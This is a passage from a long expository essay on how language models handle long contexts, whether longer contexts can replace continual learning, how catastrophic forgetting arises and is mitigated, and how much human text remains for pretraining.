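Some of these sharp drops come from the test software, which cut out the middle of any input longer than a model's window, so the model may never have seen the answer. This probably explains much of the drop in Claude Opus 4.5, since Opus 4.6 was the first Opus model with a million-token window. It can't fully explain the drop in GLM-4.7, because Roig found that its accuracy fell from 83% at 128,000 tokens to 57% at 200,000, which is still inside its window.

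The losses also varied by skill. When the range extended to a million tokens, GPT-5.2's score on the eight-item MRCR test fell from 88.2 to 47.3, and its score for finding the passages that answer a question fell from 74.9 to 30.5. But it still scored 98.0 at sorting texts into categories after seeing labelled examples in the context. Cutting the middle of the input could produce this pattern, because losing many of the examples does less harm than losing the one passage with the answer. Cutting is less likely to explain the similar pattern in Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose predecessor already had a million-token window. Its MRCR score fell from 85.0 to 49.7, while its score on the labelling task stayed high at 98.3.

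Scores on artificial tests only roughly predicted scores on practical ones. At lengths up to 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 ranked third on the artificial tests and twelfth on the practical tests that varied in length, while Kimi-K2.6 ranked eighteenth and sixth. Rankings on MRCR and on code were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07.

### Whether reasoning models degrade less

One reply to such results is that reasoning models use long contexts more accurately. They write out intermediate steps before answering, so they can copy a fact from a distant part of the input into their recent text and work from the copy.

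ATLAS seems to support this. Of its 15 reasoning models, 11 lost less than 25% of their score when the range extended to a million tokens, while the 11 non-reasoning models lost between 19.8% and 60.5%. But the reasoning group includes every Claude, GPT and Gemini model in the study, while the non-reasoning models are all open, and several are small or old. Huang and colleagues call the pattern a correlation.

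They ran three models both ways, which makes a fairer comparison. The shares below follow from their published scores.

| Model | Mode | Up to 128,000 tokens | Up to 1 million tokens | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Reasoning | 71.0 | 54.4 | 23.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Non-reasoning | 63.1 | 50.6 | 19.8% |
| GLM-5 | Reasoning | 64.3 | 44.3 | 31.2% |
| GLM-5 | Non-reasoning | 49.5 | 37.3 | 24.6% |
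| Kimi-K2.5 | Reasoning | 64.3 | 47.1 | 26.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Non-reasoning | 60.1 | 40.6 | 32.4% |

Reasoning improved all three models' scores over both ranges, but only Kimi-K2.5 lost a smaller share of its score as inputs got longer with reasoning on. So reasoning raises scores but doesn't reliably reduce that loss. This evidence covers only three models, and the test software may have made reasoning look worse than it is. If the software cut the answer out of the longest inputs, the models couldn't recover it by reasoning, and the mode with the higher starting score would have fallen further.

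### Long inputs without distractions

Long inputs might hurt simply because they contain distracting text. To test this, Du and colleagues took short problems that models could often solve and split each into the evidence, meaning the facts, and the question. They put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two and made the filler less distracting in three stages:

1. Essays by the investor Paul Graham.
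2. Blank spaces, which carry almost no information.
3. Masked tokens, which get an attention weight of zero. The model could then attend only to the evidence and the question, just as in the short problem, but the two were further apart.

Accuracy fell even with masking. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 97% to 47% at adding three numbers from a list of 50, from 86.1% to 66.5% on school mathematics, and from 57.3% to 7.3% on short programming tasks. Mistral 7B, the other model in the experiment, lost between 7.9 and 34 percentage points on the four tasks.

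Du and colleagues also tried moving the evidence next to the question and putting all the blank spaces in front of both. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. Their conclusion that length alone does harm goes slightly too far, because neither version removed both the filler and the distance between evidence and question. The masked version kept the distance, and the version with adjacent evidence kept 30,000 spaces that the model could attend to. The masking result fits the shortage of long-distance training examples, and Du and colleagues likewise point to a bias towards certain positions that models acquire in training.

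The larger commercial models of the time did better. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every addition right. GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics, and Gemini gained 6. Claude apparently lost 68 points on exam questions, but its figures need some caution. Its published results for two other tasks are identical at every length, which looks like a copying error.

The experiment also suggested a remedy, in which the model first copies out the relevant facts and then solves the problem in a fresh context that contains only the copy. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the prompt, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on a standard long-context test. The method works only if the model can find the right facts.

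### How attention could become diluted

Because softmax weights always add up to 1, each extra token takes a little weight away from the others. Suppose the one relevant token scores 10 higher than each of *n* distractors, and the distractors all have the same score. The weight on the relevant token is then

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + *n*)

where e¹⁰ is about 22,026.

| Distractors | Weight on the relevant token |
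|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% |
| 22,026 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% |

The relevant token matches equally well in every row, but at a million tokens almost all of the output comes from distractors. The token's lead would have to grow from 10 to about 17 to keep its weight at 96%.

Several things can offset this in real models. They have many attention heads, and perhaps only one needs to find the token. Training can make a head produce larger leads, which sharpens its attention. Most distractors probably score far below the strongest ones, so they take up less weight than in the example. Designs such as DeepSeek's apply softmax to only a limited number of selected entries, which stops *n* from growing in those layers. Later layers may also recover a faint signal if the distractors' values largely cancel out.

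Similar items can dilute attention even in a short text. If the right poem about tapirs scores only 1 higher than each of seven others, it gets 28% of the eight poems' combined attention weight, and a smaller share of the total once other tokens are counted.

There is little direct evidence of how much dilution matters in practice. In *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, Wang, Min and Zou (2026) list it as one cause of a drop in Qwen2.5-7B's reading-comprehension score, from about 0.56 to 0.30, as inputs grew from 40% to 50% of the context window. But they tested one small model, and each length had different texts and questions, so harder material could have caused some of the drop. Du and colleagues masked tokens in two small models, which gave those tokens no attention weight, and accuracy still fell, so dilution can't be the full explanation in those models.

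### Invented answers

When a document doesn't contain the answer to a question, a model should say so. Roig, who works for the software vendor Kamiwaza AI, used 172 billion tokens to measure how often models invent an answer instead. He filled a database with made-up facts, generated documents from it with fixed templates, and wrote questions whose answers he could check against the database. Some questions asked about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document left out, so any specific answer to them had to be invented.

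He tested 35 open models at 32,000 tokens, 26 of them at 128,000 and 11 at 200,000. The lowest shares of trap questions that any model answered with inventions were 1.19%, 3.19% and 10.25% respectively, with each model at its best randomness setting. The typical model invented answers to about a quarter of the trap questions even at 32,000 tokens.

The jump from 3.19% to 10.25% overstates the effect of length, because the two figures come from different models. GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate at the two shorter lengths, but its context window was too short for the third. The rate for Qwen3 Next, the best model at 200,000 tokens, rose much more gently, from 7.04% to 7.99% to 10.25%. GLM 4.6 also started at 7.04%, but rose to 13.75% and then 69.53%. A few weak models invented less at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000.

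A model that was good at finding facts could still invent them. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions about a single document but made up answers to half of the trap questions, which were about things the document didn't contain. A needle test would miss this because the answers to its questions are always in the text. Roig tested no commercial models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, and ran the experiments around Christmas 2025, so his rates may not apply to the best models of late 2026.

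### Scores in late 2026

The eight-item MRCR test shows recent progress most clearly. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compared several models in March, and the software developer Simon Willison reported GPT-6 Astra's scores in September. The table lists models in order of release.

| Model | Input length | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
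| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% | Willison |

Astra scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. Small differences in the table mean little. R&D World cautions that Anthropic reported the 76% itself and that the test has changed over time, and it quotes 26.3% for Gemini 3 Pro from Google's own evaluation. But differences in who ran the test and which version they used can't easily explain the gap of about 60 points between GPT-5.4 and Astra.

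Newer models aren't always better at using long contexts. According to allthings.how, which cites Anthropic's system card, the score at a million tokens fell from 78.3% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 32.2% with Opus 4.7, and the score at 256,000 tokens fell from 91.9% to 59.2%, even though Opus 4.7 was better at programming. Developers evidently have to work on long-context accuracy separately, and can reduce it while improving something else.

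Models were less accurate at reasoning over long inputs, at least in May. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* then listed Claude Mythos Preview at 80.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 61.5% and GPT-5.5 at 45.4% on GraphWalks problems longer than 128,000 tokens. Astra's MRCR score doesn't show whether Astra has overcome this weakness, because MRCR tests whether a model can find and reproduce a passage, not whether it can draw conclusions from many. Artificial Analysis found a decline in Astra's reasoning across large documents, which suggests that it may not have.

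## Whether a longer context can replace learning on the job

People get better at a job by doing it. A language model with frozen weights can keep what it learns on the job only in its context or in saved files. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough or a model needs continual learning that changes its weights.

### The case for context and Patel's reply

Patel sets out the case for longer contexts in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* before arguing against it. Employers often say that new staff aren't worth their cost for the first six months. If six months of work fitted into a context window, a model could look back at all of it without changing its weights. On this view, it also matters little that models learn inefficiently during training, because developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. How well a model learns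 within a session matters more, and that has been improving.

Patel replies that a key-value cache can't keep growing as a model learns from more users. He also thinks compression helps people generalise, because someone who can't retain every detail has to retain the pattern. He thinks the laboratories are wasting their most valuable data. By his estimate, 30–50% of a laboratory's computation goes to serving users. That work shows what organisations want from a model and where the model goes wrong, but does little to improve it.

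Patel's comparison with human memory is shakier. He says that people have no separate, growing store for recent experience, but Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes something in the brain that looks a little like one. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes slowly.

Anthropic's staff have been more optimistic. Amodei said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that it would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that models would transform the world even without continual learning. That could be true even if Patel is right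 about the gap.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel gives an example of what models are missing. A biologist told an AI researcher that her work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. The researcher replied that image classification is a standard problem and a model could easily be trained for it. Patel argues that it isn't worthwhile to build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task, when a person just picks these things up. But a model with good enough in-context learning might also pick them up, from a page of instructions and a few labelled slides. The example shows that jobs require learning workplace-specific tasks with little effort, but it doesn't show that this learning has to change the model's weights.

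### How much text six months of work contains

Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. Someone who spent all of it reading at 250 words a minute would read:

1,000 hours × 60 minutes × 250 words = 15 million words, or about 20 million tokens

A million-token window holds 50 hours of this, a little more than one working week.

At the per-token cache sizes worked out earlier, 20 million tokens would take up about 6.6 TB of memory in a model with the dimensions of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, but only about 18 GB in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Patel's objection about the growing cache is therefore fairly weak for an AI that does one person's job, but much stronger for a model that learns from everybody. Even with DeepSeek's design, a shared cache covering 100,000 such jobs would take up about 1.8 petabytes, and the model would have to find the relevant entries among 2 trillion tokens.

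Twenty million tokens may also be an underestimate, because people learn from what they see and hear as well as from text. An agent writing 50 tokens a second would also add 180 million tokens of its own in 1,000 hours. But much of what passes through an office is repetitive or irrelevant, so a good summary might be far shorter. Accuracy is a constraint as well as memory. Many models already become less accurate well before a million tokens, and six months of reading is 20 times that.

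### Keeping the weights fixed and managing the context

The benchmark paper *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes every kind of continual learning with one equation:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the surrounding software has saved, e is the latest experience, and U is the rule for updating. When the weights are fixed, θ stays the same and all learning has to go into s. Developers have several tools for this:

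- **Summaries.** When the window is nearly full, the model summarises the work so far, and the software starts a new context with the summary. Developers call this compaction.
- **Notes.** The model writes facts and lessons to a file that it can open later.
- **Retrieval.** The software stores old documents and attempts, searches them for anything that resembles the current task, and adds what it finds to the context.
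- **Recursive calls.** The model passes pieces of a long text to fresh copies of itself and reads only their answers.

*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) combines notes with retrieval in an agent that repairs code over 12 rounds, where the same families of problem keep coming back. After a task, the agent proposes a skill, a short instruction for similar tasks. The system tests whether the skill helps, files it under the family it came from, and retrieves it only for tasks in that family. With the same skills and repairs, retrieving by family instead of using one memory for everything raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816.

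In 27 more comparisons, with the tasks in random order, the gain was smaller. Memory sorted by family scored 0.063 higher than a single shared memory and 0.055 higher than an agent that never updated its memory, so the shared memory did very slightly worse than no updates. An instruction that helps with one kind of bug can be bad advice for another. Sorting by family avoids this, but real tasks seldom fall into such clear families.

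Saved lessons can also improve as they accumulate. In Google Research's *ReasoningBank*, an agent that browsed websites began with simple rules such as looking for page links. After working on more problems, it wrote rules about checking its results against the page's active filters. The weakness of all these methods is that someone or something has to decide what to keep before knowing what will matter. A note may also describe a skill without conveying it, as when a model reads "Macrophages look grainy on our slides" but can't see the grain.

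Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) describes a method between saving text and changing weights. It uses gradient descent to train a much smaller key-value cache to use in place of the document's full one, while the model's weights stay fixed. This takes extra computation in advance, which is worthwhile when many users ask about the same document.

### Why new training erases old skills

An alternative to a longer context is to train the model on what it experiences, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new badly damages earlier abilities. Researchers described the problem in 1989, and Transformer reports some evidence that it may be worse in larger language models.

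A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, can show the problem. Suppose its output for the input (*x*, *y*) is *ax* + *by*. The old task requires an output of 2 for the input (1, 1), and the model has learned *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. The new task requires an output of 3 for the input (1, 0). Training on the new task alone raises *a* to 3 and leaves *b* at 1, since *b* makes no difference when *y* is 0. The model now outputs 4 instead of 2 on the old task.

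The model could have solved both tasks with the weights *a* = 3 and *b* = −1, but nothing in the new training preserved its performance on the old task. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* groups the remedies into replay, regularisation and added capacity.

Replay mixes old examples with the new ones. In the small model, this gives *a* = 3 and *b* = −1, the right answer. In a large model, it requires keeping or regenerating a good sample of the old training data and using more compute to train on it again.

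Regularisation discourages changes to weights that earlier tasks depend on. DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation, from 2017, adds a penalty for each weight, equal to its estimated importance times the square of its change. In the small model, both weights matter equally to the old task. If the penalty counts as much as the error on the new task, *a* stops at 2. The model then forgets less of the old task but also learns less of the new one, answering 3 where it should answer 2, and 2 where it should answer 3.

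Adding capacity means training new weights while leaving the old ones unchanged. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, two thin matrices of rank 8 have 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. According to Transformer, this works for small updates but not for large changes in skill. The software also has to select which additions to load for each task.

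Self-distillation fine-tuning, a more recent proposal from MIT, uses the same model as teacher and student. The student writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's reasoning, so it stays closer to its existing behavior than it would if it copied outside examples. Geeky Gadgets' *Why AI Models Forget & How MIT Fixed It With Knowledge Retention* reports that the method retains more knowledge than ordinary fine-tuning but takes more computation.

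Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed make the boldest claim. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. Ordinary backpropagation works out how each weight contributed to an error, so that gradient descent can adjust the weight. Continual backpropagation also keeps a running estimate of how useful each unit in the network is. It periodically gives a few of the least useful units new random incoming weights, sets their outgoing connections to zero so that the reset doesn't disturb the output, and protects them from further resets for a while so they have time to become useful.

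This mainly addresses a related problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network gets worse at learning new things after long training. Fresh units restore the ability to learn, but they don't by themselves stop new learning from overwriting useful weights, as happened to *a* in the small model. Sutton's claim is about the ideas behind the algorithm, and a version that also protected useful units might do more. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously, but "totally curable" is a forecast until they demonstrate it in a large language model.

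### Updating some weights during use

Test-time training continues to train a model on the user's text as the model processes it, using the same next-token prediction as pretraining. After each stretch of text, the software updates some of the model's weights, which then hold a compressed version of the text so far. NVIDIA describes a form of this in which the computation per token stays constant however long the text is. The developers prepare the model by choosing starting weights that work well after such updates, rather than before them.

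If the software discards these changes at the end of the session, the method is a more efficient kind of context. It becomes continual learning only if the changes last and are useful later.

Google's Titans design limits the risk of forgetting by leaving the main model frozen while a small memory module changes its own weights in response to surprising input. Google's Nested Learning extends the idea to several speeds, with some parts of the network adapting to the immediate context, others changing slowly, and the deepest layers staying mostly fixed. According to IBM, a prototype called Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer and was more accurate on common-sense questions. Hope and Titans also beat two rival designs at finding specific information hidden in long texts. These language tests don't measure whether a model is better at a job after three months of doing it.

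The method carries risks even if it works. Gabe Goodhart of IBM points out that companies trust models partly because a model with static weights behaves the same from one day to the next. A model that learns from each user could become thousands of different versions that nobody has tested. Transformer adds that hostile users could teach it to be racist, and that enough updates from well-meaning users could gradually undo its original training.

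### Retraining on logs

A developer can avoid live updates by saving records of the model's work and training on them later. The developer removes private material, selects the attempts that succeeded or that users corrected, and mixes them with older data to limit forgetting. The developer then trains a new version, tests it, and releases it with fixed weights. Every user benefits from the training on some users' records.

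A reader commenting on Patel's December essay suggests that updating a model could amount to continual learning if developers went from an update every few months to one every month and then every week. The reader also argues that we should judge the whole fleet of copies instead of one. A fleet might need 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a skill, but with tens of thousands of copies it could still learn faster. This approach fails for skills with few chances to practise, such as winning a war.

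Developers publish little about how much their models gain from usage logs, so this route is harder to assess than the others. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) aims to offer such learning as a service, so that deployed agents adapt from accumulated experience without losing earlier abilities. Patel expects diminishing returns, with the first 1,000 AI consultants each learning a great deal from their clients but the millionth rarely seeing anything new.

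Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik object that AI systems still depend too much on people to learn. Human experts collect the data, design the training and rebuild the model when it fails in a new setting, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*. In a March 2026 paper, the three propose a controller that would make these decisions itself, including when to watch, when to experiment and which data to learn from. They would develop it by simulating millions of lifetimes of learning, which would take an enormous amount of computation.

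### Learning new material from a context

Context can replace weight updates only if a model can learn something new from the text in front of it. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench to test this. Experts wrote 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. The contexts contain invented or obscure material, such as the laws of an imaginary country or a manual for a new product. Without the contexts, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks.

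When given the contexts, ten leading models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. They did worst, at 11.8%, on tasks that required working out a law from data or reasoning inside a simulation. The size of the context window can't explain these low scores, because the average input was only about 10,400 tokens.

However, a solution had to meet every one of its task's criteria, and tasks had 16.6 criteria on average. A model with a 90% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would solve only about 17% of the tasks. An average of 17.2% could therefore come from models that learned most of the material but rarely all of it.

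One of the published examples fits this reading. The context was a manual for a fleet of delivery drones, and the user demanded a function that would skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, because the manual contained no such function. But its alternative plan left out the mandatory airspace request and did not fill in the drone's number or destination. It met two of the four criteria and scored zero. An assistant like this would be useful in a job but would need supervision.

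All ten models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how Astra would do. Newer models don't always score higher here, though. GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points below GPT-5.1.

### Getting better over a series of tasks

CL-bench supplies the right material in advance. An employee usually has to discover it. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested whether agents improve over a series of related tasks. (They also shorten the name to CL-Bench, but the two benchmarks are separate.)

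In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table and column names. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer, so an agent that remembers what the columns mean should improve. Halfway through, the database changes and some of that knowledge becomes wrong.

To separate learning from existing ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, with and without its memory of earlier tasks, and calculated:

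gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 out of 1 without memory and 0.55 with it has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25%. The table shows average gains across six areas of work.

| What carries over between tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The full history, in the context | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| History with automatic compaction (Claude Code or Codex) | 23.9% | 14.6% |
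| Memories that the Mem0 software extracts and retrieves | not tested | 20.2% |
| Notes that the model keeps | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| A playbook of lessons (ACE) | not tested | 8.6% |

Keeping the full history did as well as or better than the more elaborate methods. Asawa and colleagues conclude that it outperforms dedicated memory systems, which is slightly too strong, since with GPT-5.4 Mem0 matched its gain, and many of the margins of error overlap. Still, the playbook produced less than half the gain of keeping the full history and cost more than three times as much, at $62.80 per run.

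This only partly supports the case for long contexts. Each series had tens of tasks, so much of the history could fit in the context window, which wouldn't be true of months of work. Even the best system missed three quarters of the possible improvement. Agents often persisted in early mistakes despite feedback, or read too much into the latest result. Patel would expect this from systems that store experience without compressing it into weights. But Asawa and colleagues didn't test any method that updates weights, so we can't tell whether one would have done better.

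How much memory helps an agent also depends on the choice and order of tasks. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary series of tasks with series designed so that parts of earlier solutions could be reused later. The memory systems' results differed clearly on the designed series but barely on the ordinary ones. On the ordinary series and on separate held-out tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agent worse. How much an AI employee would gain from its memory probably depends on how repetitive the job is.

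*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, has the most realistic tasks and newer models. It contains 120 series of five assignments, each set in one of 89 professional roles, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The weights stay fixed, but agents keep their notes and skills. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the series. Feedback and a second attempt raised the pass rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points across the 17 systems tested.

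These scores measure success at hard work, not learning. An agent with a constant 76% chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass about 47% of all assignments and finish about 25% of the series, close to what Opus 5 did. Opus 5 may still have learned something, because later assignments may be harder and learning may have made up for the added difficulty. To find out, one would need to run the same assignments without the saved notes, as Asawa and colleagues did.

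### What better context management did for Astra

The strongest evidence that managing context helps is GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, where it scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The higher score also cost less, $19,000 compared with $26,000 according to ARC Prize, presumably because Astra repeated less of its earlier work.

ARC Prize also observed that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, using its own shorthand to keep track. This weakens Patel's argument about compression, because Astra found the pattern behind its experience and used it without any change to its weights.

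The 37-point difference may come partly from Astra working under unfamiliar conditions, rather than from a general limit on what notes can do. OpenAI trains its models to work with their past reasoning available and with summaries of long conversations. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which struggled to learn over time when the software discarded its reasoning and cut off the oldest part of the conversation. The Provider Adapter harness both kept the hidden reasoning and compacted long histories, so these figures don't show how much each change contributed.

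The scores also don't measure learning over months. Each game is short and closed, and Astra needs to remember how that game works. An employee also has to carry lessons from one project to the next, notice when they are out of date, and recognise which ones apply. Continual Learning Bench comes closer to testing this, and the models did much worse on it.

### Douglas's forecast

By November 2026, there was no good public evidence that continual learning had been solved in the "satisfying" way Douglas predicted. In the October exam, the leading agents still had fixed weights and relied on saved notes, and the best of them failed to finish more than three quarters of the series. Anthropic may have better unpublished results, and people could disagree about what counts as "satisfying". Someone who only wants an agent that gets through a long project might already be satisfied with compaction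 and a notes file.

In December 2025, Patel made a more cautious forecast. He expected laboratories to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and he expected it to be real progress, but he thought reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. He compared continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 made famous in 2020 and developers are still improving.

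## How much human text is left and how efficiently models learn from it

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, which takes an enormous amount of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computation developers spend on pretraining grows fourfold each year, while the text on the web grows by 3%. If better models need more of both, developers will run short of text before they run short of computation.

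### The Chinchilla rule and the move beyond it

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more text. Their answer, known as the Chinchilla rule, was about 20 tokens for each weight. Training takes roughly 6 arithmetic operations per weight per token, so for N weights, D tokens and C operations:

C = 6ND and D = 20N, which gives D = √(20C / 6)

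A model with 70 billion weights should therefore be trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10^23 operations. In Patel's 2023 debate, the sceptic used this square-root relationship to estimate a data shortage.

The rule gives the best model for a given training budget, but developers also pay to run the model afterwards. A smaller model costs less to run, so they often train one on far more text than the rule recommends, which is called overtraining. Llama 3's 70-billion-weight version got about 15 trillion tokens, ten times the amount recommended for its size, and its 8-billion-weight version got nearly a hundred times the amount recommended for its own.

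The first four counts below come from the 2026 essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, and the last two from DeepSeek's reports.

| Open model | Year | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 15 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 14.8 trillion |
| Qwen 3 | 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 40 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 32 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 45 trillion |

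Such counts can include synthetic text and text that the model saw more than once. The leading commercial developers generally don't publish theirs.

### Epoch AI's estimate of the stock

The best-known estimate of how much text exists comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, started from the size of Google's index. (The figures here are from their 2024 revision.)

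250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes of text ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

After allowing for uncertainty in each figure, they settled on 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

They then lowered their estimate because much web text is of little use for training. From filtering experiments, they judged that developers could use 10–40% of it, after removing duplicates, without much loss. They also raised the estimate by up to five times because a model can train on the same text repeatedly. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a web summary of the study, gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. For example, using 20% of the 510 trillion tokens three times would give about that figure. So there may be only around 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text, and DeepSeek's 45 trillion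 is already nearly half of that.

Villalobos and colleagues forecast when a single training run will need the whole stock of text, leaving no more for a larger run. Earlier runs don't reduce the stock, because developers can train new models on the same text. The median date was 2028, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2032. It would move to 2027 if developers overtrained by a factor of five, and to 2025 if they overtrained by a factor of a hundred.

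In 2022, Epoch AI predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It later postponed that date after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than books and scientific papers, and that repeating text did little harm. Its September 2025 report, *AI in 2030*, moved the date closer, saying that public text could plausibly run out before 2027, though elsewhere the report says only before 2030.

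All these dates assume that training sets keep growing, by 2.4 times a year in the 2024 forecast and 2.7 times in the 2025 one. The published counts have grown more slowly. If training sets had grown 2.4 times a year from Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens in July 2024, they would have reached about 100 trillion by September 2026, more than twice what DeepSeek used. Commercial models may have used more, so we can't tell whether the forecast is wrong or only the open models are behind it.

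The estimate also covers only public text written by people. Villalobos and colleagues think that social platforms and messaging apps each hold about another quadrillion tokens. But training on private messages would seriously violate privacy, and they calculate that all this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Paying people to write more wouldn't help much either. Ten million people writing full time would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

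Images and video are harder to count because nobody knows how much text a second of video is equivalent to. Villalobos and colleagues thought there was too little of either to prevent a shortage, while *AI in 2030* suggests that they could increase the stock tenfold or more. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates the total for 2030, including repetition, at 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. That range is too wide to predict with much confidence when data of all kinds will run out, even before counting synthetic data.

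### Training on the same text again

In the standard experiments on repetition, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that four passes over a text improved a model's predictions almost as much as one pass over four times as much text. After that, each extra pass helped less. They estimated that repeating a text could make it at most as useful as 3 to 15 times as much new text.

Repeating the same text can add only so much. For example, if each pass were worth 90% of the one before, four passes would be worth about 3.4 passes over fresh text, ten would be worth about 6.5, and no number of passes could be worth more than ten.

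But extra passes can make a model worse. Kim and colleagues trained models on just 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. With the usual training settings, too many passes caused overfitting, meaning the models fit their training text so closely that they got worse at predicting new text. Making the model bigger eventually had the same effect, and one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. In the 2023 formula, however, more passes always help. According to Kim and colleagues, Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged the problem and left out most of the overfitted runs when they fitted the formula.

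Kim and colleagues found two remedies. The first was much stronger weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step and so discourages memorisation. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Bigger models then did better again, and the penalty for predicting new text followed this formula, with N in billions of weights:

penalty = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

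Even an infinitely large model would therefore have a penalty of 3.43, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 31. The second remedy was to train several models separately and average their predictions. Averaging just three models with 300 million weights each gave a lower penalty than the infinitely large model would. With both remedies combined, training needed only about a fifth as much text to match the results of the usual method. One small model trained to imitate eight kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

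This is a large saving, but 200 million tokens is less than 1/200,000 of what DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on. Kim and colleagues predict from their scaling formulas that the saving will persist with more text, but nobody has published a test at the scale of a leading model. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) gives some reason for caution, because it found that each extra pass did more damage than the last, especially for larger models and smaller collections of text. Leading models and their training sets are both very large, so it isn't obvious which effect would be stronger.

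Other training methods may work better with repeated text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes evidence that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words in any order, can overtake ordinary models when both train repeatedly on the same text. One likely reason is that each pass hides different words, so the model has new words to predict in the same sentence.

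In post-training, repeating data can work better than adding new data. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared many passes over a small set of long worked solutions with one pass over a larger set, using the same amount of compute. Repeating the small set could give better results, and in one comparison it caused less forgetting of earlier knowledge. This doesn't solve the data shortage in pretraining, where the model also has to acquire knowledge of the world.

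### A child's words and a model's tokens

Needing so much text may also be a sign that models learn badly, as the sceptic in Patel's debate suggested. Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from each example or attempt, and people seem to be far ahead of models. Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and that it isn't clear they have become much more efficient learners.

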